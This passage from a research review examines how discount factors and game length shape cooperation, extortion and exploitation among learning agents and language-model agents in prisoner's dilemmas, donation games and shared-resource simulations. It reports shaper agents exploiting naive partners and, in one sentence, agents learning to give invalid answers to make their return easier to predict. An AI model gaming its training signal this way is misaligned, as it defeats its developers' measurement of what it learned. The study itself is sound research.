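Removing the naive partners also led to defection, even with COALA-PG. Learning-aware agents do not update during a long episode, so when they play only each other, none of them has a partner whose learning it can observe or influence within its horizon. Counting rewards over 20 inner episodes supports cooperation only if some partners learn during those episodes.

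The naive partners also change which strategies are equilibria. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium in an ordinary repeated game but not in the mixed group, because an agent can gain by sometimes rewarding a naive partner's cooperation, which makes that partner more cooperative later. In the simplified version, agents that started out almost certain to defect in every state learned to cooperate. Mutual tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium either, because a slightly different strategy shaped naive partners faster. The agents that moved away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

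Agents largely cooperated even when only one of the pair used the correct weighting. When the researchers trained COALA-PG agents with M-FOS agents and naive learners, the two learning-aware types each earned about 0.85 against the other, close to the 1 that full cooperation yields.

The researchers also tested the method in CleanUp-lite, a grid game in which apples grow more slowly as a river becomes polluted. Cleaning the river takes time away from harvesting, and an agent can freeze its partner for five steps. In the mixed group, a long episode joined only five inner episodes of 64 steps. The COALA-PG agents froze each other less often, divided the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with the other methods.

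In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently tried to repeat the prisoner's dilemma results, rebuilding COALA-PG because the original code was not available. Their version reproduced the extortion of naive partners but not the cooperation in mixed groups. The reconstruction could contain an error, or the cooperation could depend on details of training, so the evidence for extortion is currently stronger than the evidence for cooperation.

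### When looking further ahead prevents cooperation

LOLA can also look further ahead by simulating several naive learning steps instead of one. Meulemans and colleagues tested look-aheads of 1 to 20 steps at γ = 0.95. Pairs of agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little with many steps.

The earnings were low because the two agents each held out for the larger share and neither gave in. Their policies were not unconditional defection. When the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 steps and paired it with a new naive learner, it extorted the learner.

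They attribute the change to where the simulation starts. LOLA begins with the partner's actual parameters and then simulates naive learning. After one or two steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort. After 20 steps, the simulated partner has become compliant, unlike the real one, so the calculation favours extortion. Mixing in the ordinary gradient, which treats the partner's present policy as fixed, improved the results at long look-aheads. At 20 steps, the LOLA gradient had a weight of only 0.4 in the mixture.

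A longer horizon across episodes therefore helps only if the agent predicts its partner's learning correctly. The horizon within an episode was the same at every look-ahead, so a change in γ cannot explain the cooperation or its loss.

### Partners that adapt within an episode

If a partner adapts fast enough, its learning fits inside a single episode and an ordinary return already includes the effects. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were recurrent sequence models that played 100-round games with the same payoffs as in the COALA-PG experiments. Half the games were against another learning agent, and the rest were against fixed strategies with one round of memory and randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating.

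The agents did not know which partner they had, so they had to infer its strategy from its moves and adapt during the game. This in-context learning changes an agent's behaviour but not its network's weights. It replaces the naive learner's updates, so the method needs no separate class of naive partners and no joined episodes.

Both training methods led to cooperation. One was a standard actor-critic method with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 rounds, the length of the game. The other chose moves by simulating 15 rounds ahead with a learned model. The researchers did not vary either horizon, but the second result suggests that a short horizon can be enough when partners adapt within a few rounds.

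Two comparisons show that patience and memory were not enough to produce cooperation. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting, although they could still remember the whole game. They also defected when told at the start which partner they had. In both cases they no longer needed to work out a partner's strategy during play, so they had little reason to learn to adapt.

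The researchers then reproduced the path from extortion to cooperation in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best reply during a game. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two extortionate agents trained against each other then became more cooperative. With the actor-critic method, this last stage was unstable, and some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

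### What a naive partner can lose

The same foresight can leave a naive partner worse off than mutual defection would. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small language model to play 20-round games with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Two naive learners ended up defecting and each earned 1 per round. They then trained one agent, the shaper, to maximise its total reward over five consecutive games while its partner updated after each game. The shaper's input included a running count of past outcomes. After training, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10.

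This goes beyond extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, where the partner does best to cooperate. Here the partner could have secured at least 1 per round by always defecting. If it had earned that much, the shaper could have averaged at most 3.67. The shaper therefore exploited both the partner's incentives and the partner's failure to learn a better reply.

To test whether the extra information explained the result, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a similar count but cleared it after every game. Both agents again earned 1.00. All the learners used γ = 1, so leaving rewards within a game undiscounted did not help either. However, the shaper both remembered earlier games and counted rewards across them, while this learner did neither, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

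The longer horizon also made training harder. The shaper's value estimates had to cover from one to a hundred remaining rounds, and early errors were large enough to destabilise learning. Some agents learned to give invalid answers, which made their return easier to predict. The researchers addressed this by giving value errors much less weight in training.

Lee and colleagues found similar exploitation with DUOS, a learned rule for changing an agent's policy after each match. They trained the rule to maximise the agent's return over up to 100 updates. By the end of 50 test matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a naive partner was cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4 percent. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the start, the partner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. The exploitation thus depended on how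 the agent changed its policy as its partner learned.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4 percent of rounds. This is weak evidence that a long horizon makes self-interested agents cooperate, because training against a copy credited each agent with the average of both agents' payoffs. Under that objective, cooperation is the better choice even in a single round.

The next table compares what naive partners earned per round in three studies.

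| Study | Partner updates counted in training | Long-horizon agent | Naive partner | Both defect | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | 1 | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2 | −1 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 5 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 | 3 |
| Lee and colleagues | up to 100 | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1 | 3 |

LOLA's partner earned less than LOLA but more than it would have from mutual defection. The other two partners earned less than they would have if both agents had always defected. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to the number of updates. A long horizon does not always harm the partner. In CleanUp-lite, COALA-PG agents trained over 100 inner episodes left most of the cleaning to their naive partners, but those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods.

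How an agent uses its influence over its partner's learning depends on its payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma of *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent made its partner more cooperative so that it could profit by defecting. When two agents instead controlled parts of one simulated robot and shared its reward, accounting for the partner's learning made little difference, because the partner's ordinary updates already benefited both.

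Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper still received only 4 for exploiting a cooperator, so mutual cooperation became its best outcome. It earned 5.88 per round and its partner 2.86, whereas two naive learners with the same payoffs still defected and earned 1 each.

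## Language-model agents told how long a game will last

In most of the earlier cases, the discount factor γ was a setting in the training code that the agents could not see. An agent built on a large language model can instead be told in its prompt that γ is 0.5 or that the game has 36 rounds. The agent can use this information as it does the payoff table, and the model's weights stay the same whatever number the prompt contains.

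The same model can therefore play at γ = 0.1 and at γ = 0.99 without further training, so slow learning or noisy value estimates cannot explain a difference in its behaviour. But the model need not weigh later rewards by the stated γ. It may ignore the number, misread it or repeat a textbook rule. The language models that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained belong with the earlier cases, because rewards from the game changed their weights.

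### Donations, gossip and three discount factors

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested eight language models in a donation game with c = 1 and b = 5. In each round, a donor decides whether to help a recipient, and each then takes the opposite role in its next encounter, with a different agent. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. But it can post a public message about the donor, and later donors can refuse to help an agent with a bad reputation. Helping those who have helped others is called indirect reciprocity.

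Suppose everyone helps only agents with a clean record. A donor that always helps then pays c now, receives b at its next encounter, and so on, for a return of

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1−γ²).

A donor that always refuses earns 0, so helping is worthwhile when the discount factor γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. The return from helping is −0.51 at γ = 0.1 and 2 at γ = 0.5.

The prompt told each agent to maximise its own discounted reward. The table gives the percentage of donation decisions in which agents cooperated, averaged over five random seeds. In the first three columns, the prompt said the game would continue indefinitely, and in the last, exactly 36 rounds, with γ = 0.99.

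| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | 36 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27 | 90 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 62 | 60 | 0 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24 | 1 | 94 | 54 |
| Kimi-K2 | 52 | 65 | 73 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 36 | 69 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 97 | 98 | 2 |

The researchers class the last four as reasoning models. Their average cooperation rate rises from 14 percent at γ = 0.1 to 85 percent at γ = 0.99, while that of the four chat models rises from 50 to 87 percent. The two DeepSeek rows give the clearest comparison because they show the same model with extended reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, it never cooperated below the threshold.

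Several models were exceptions. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost always, whatever the prompt said about the future. Kimi-K2 cooperated in about half of its decisions at γ = 0.1, where helping loses money even if everyone else reciprocates. The prompt also called every agent "far-sighted", which fits badly with a γ of 0.1 and may have encouraged some cooperation there. LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated less at 0.5 than at 0.1, but with five seeds this could be chance. Several averages have standard errors above 20 percentage points. Universal defection is an equilibrium at every γ, so low cooperation above the threshold is not a mistake in the way that cooperation below it is.

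A control without gossip suggests that the reasoning models did more than react to a high discount factor. In an indefinite game with γ = 0.99, all four defected every time when no messages could reach later donors. They had nothing to gain from cooperating, like agents whose partners have no memory.

The games described as indefinite also stopped after 36 rounds, so the last two columns differ only in the prompt. Besides the length, the prompt included a hint about method. Agents in the finite game were told to use backward induction, which leads to defection in every round, while agents in the indefinite game were told to check whether a single deviation would increase their payoff. Without the hints, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still cooperated fully at γ = 0.99, while Kimi-K2's cooperation rate fell from 73 to 46 percent. The researchers removed the hints only in the indefinite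 games at γ = 0.99, so it is unclear whether the models would have worked out for themselves that they should defect in a finite game or at a low γ.

The meaning of γ = 0.5 is also unclear. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so each agent plays in only 8 of the 36 rounds. The reported returns are consistent with discounting once per encounter, and the threshold of 0.2 is based on the same assumption. But the prompt describes discounting over rounds. An agent that applied 0.5 to every round, with an average of 4.5 rounds between its encounters, would have an effective discount factor of only 0.04 per encounter and should defect.

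### Games that may end after any round

Telling an agent the probability that a game will end after each round gives it the same kind of information as a discount factor. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which models from OpenAI and Google played each other and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. The prompt stated a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance that the match would end after each round. Strategies with higher scores in one phase received more places in the next.

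Google's Gemini models defected more as the expected future shortened, while OpenAI's became more forgiving when the termination probability rose from 10 to 25 percent. These probabilities correspond to discount factors of 0.9 and 0.75, both above the thresholds for sustaining cooperation with grim trigger (1/2) and tit-for-tat (2/3). Only the third condition, with a factor of 0.25, rules out steady cooperation. Gemini's change between the first two conditions therefore fits a general rule that a shorter future favours defection, but cooperation was still the best response to both of these strategies. Other strategies in the tournament had other thresholds, and each condition ran only once, so the difference could also have come from the mix of opponents or from chance.

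The models also wrote a justification for each move, almost 32,000 in all. In one, Gemini justified defecting on the grounds that the 25 percent chance of an ending was a reason to maximise its points in the short term. Its partner was playing a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten, so the partner's two earlier defections were responses to Gemini's own. If Gemini had also defected in the round before, cooperating from then on would have earned it 9.3 points on average, compared with 5.6 for defecting from then on. Gemini could not be sure which strategy it faced, but the example shows that a model can mention the horizon without drawing the right conclusion from it.

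Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used six language models to repeat Dal Bó's comparison of random and fixed endings. The prompt gave either the continuation probability or the exact number of rounds. Like people, the models cooperated more when future interaction was possible. Across the study, which also included rock-paper-scissors, they followed rules like this more rigidly than people did and adapted less to changes in the game. Because the prompts closely follow a well-known experiment, a model could also have learned the human pattern from its training text.

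In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They saw the number of the current round but not the total, and cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through the last round. People who know the length usually stop cooperating near the end. The result is equally consistent with agents that respond to a known ending and agents that cooperate whatever the horizon. Telling a second group that the game has 15 rounds would distinguish the two.

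### A shared resource for 120 rounds

The longest of these games, a test of restraint, comes from *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026). It uses GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents harvest from a pool of up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and the remainder then doubles, up to 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5. If each agent takes 10 from a full pool, the remaining 50 units grow back to 100, and the group can continue indefinitely.

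A game normally lasts 12 rounds, but the researchers also ran 120-round games. They compared several reasoning templates, which are instructions for how an agent should think before it acts. In their own template, they instruct each agent to work out a division of labour from the shared situation and its assigned role, instead of predicting what the others will do. In the fishing version of the game, agents with this template kept the pool at capacity until the final rounds, which they knew in advance, and then used it up. The pool collapsed earlier under the two best alternative templates.

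Fish left after the last round are worth nothing, so the group should empty the pool in that round. Emptying it one round early yields 100 units, while waiting yields 150. A single agent, however, can earn more by acting sooner. Suppose the other four take 10 units each until the last round, when all five take 20. With k rounds left, counting the current one, an agent that shows the same restraint earns 10(k−1) + 20 units. Before the last round, it could instead take everything the others leave and earn 60 at once, which is more than restraint would earn it when two, three or four rounds remain. Depletion in the final rounds could therefore reflect either a sensible plan for the group or competition between its members to take the fish first.

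Retaliation does not seem to explain the agents' earlier restraint. In the 12-round games, hiding the other agents' past harvests did not significantly shorten the pool's survival. The agents could also respond to the state of the pool, as in the degrading environments, and their template included an instruction to divide a contested resource into shares.

The same template did much worse in two other versions of the game, which present the same rules as a shared pasture and a polluted river. Half of the 120-round games had ended by round 12 in the pasture and by round 28 at the river. The collapse typically came in a single round, when the agents divided the whole pool by five instead of the half they could safely take. If the risk of collapse were constant, the pasture figure would imply a risk of 5.6 percent per round, and only about one game in a thousand would last 120 rounds. So a long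 game tests both how reliably agents repeat a correct calculation and how much they value the future. Since the payoffs and the horizon were identical in all three versions, the difference must come from how the model handled the wording. All these games used one model, with extended thinking switched off.

### More rounds when helping is free

A longer game can improve results even when there is no temptation to defect. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave each of ten agents pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps its own copy. Every agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise the group's revenue, along with the current round and the total number of rounds. Withholding a piece brings no immediate gain that future rewards must outweigh, so the game has no threshold like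 those in a social dilemma.

The total number of completed tasks naturally rises with the number of rounds, so the table compares each model with a program that always requests, sends and submits correctly.

| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 65% | 61% |
| o3 | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 6% | 4% |

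OpenAI's o3 improved most among these four, although its results varied widely between runs. It also needed only 19 messages per completed task in the longest games, compared with 44 in the shortest, which suggests that extra rounds helped the agents overcome early confusion. In a social dilemma, an experimenter could easily mistake such an improvement for reciprocity. An immediate incentive had a larger effect than extra rounds. When the researchers paid senders a 10 percent bonus, the number of tasks o3 completed in 20 rounds rose from 34 to 100, about half of what the program achieved.

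### Separating reasoning from textbook rules

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised material has limited use in their tournaments, because the endings are random and the older literature does not include games against other language models. But textbooks routinely teach that cooperation needs a long future, and a model can follow that rule without calculating. In the donation game, a model that defects at a low γ and cooperates at a high γ gives the expected answer at both 0.1 and 0.99.

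A better test would keep γ fixed and change the threshold. At γ = 0.5, lowering the benefit b from 5 to 1.5 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.67, and the return from always helping falls from 2 to −0.33. An agent that calculates should switch from cooperation to defection, while one that responds only to γ should not.

Experimenters can also disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 100-round dilemma in which the moves are called blue and yellow. In one condition the partner stays the same, and in the other it changes and the agent receives no history of the partner's behaviour. A long horizon should favour cooperation only in the first condition. However, the prompt also includes an instruction to act as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, so an experimenter studying the model's own calculations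 would have to remove it.

Measuring the effect of an uncertain ending requires comparing games of similar length. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses 200 guaranteed rounds, after which the game continues with probability 0.75 after each round, for an expected total of 203. If agents behave differently near the end of a game of similar length that stops at a known round, the difference is hard to attribute to length alone.

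A model's written justification can help show whether it did a calculation, although Yadav and colleagues caution that stated reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of determining it. At γ = 0.5 in the donation game, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner valued cooperation at about 2 and defection at about −0.333. The first figure matches the formula. The second is −γ²/(1−γ²), the return from refusing once and then helping at every later turn while nobody helps in return. These figures are specific to the game, so they are better evidence of calculation than a general remark about reputation. An experimenter could change only γ or b and check whether the figures and the decision both change at the right point.

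An experimenter could separate the effects of stated and trained horizons by using reinforcement learning to train copies of one language model on the same dilemma, each with a different γ in the training code. All the copies would then play under the same range of stated horizons. If they behaved alike at each stated horizon, they would be relying on the prompt. If copies trained at a low γ kept defecting when the prompt stated a long horizon, training would have given them a horizon that the prompt could not fully override.
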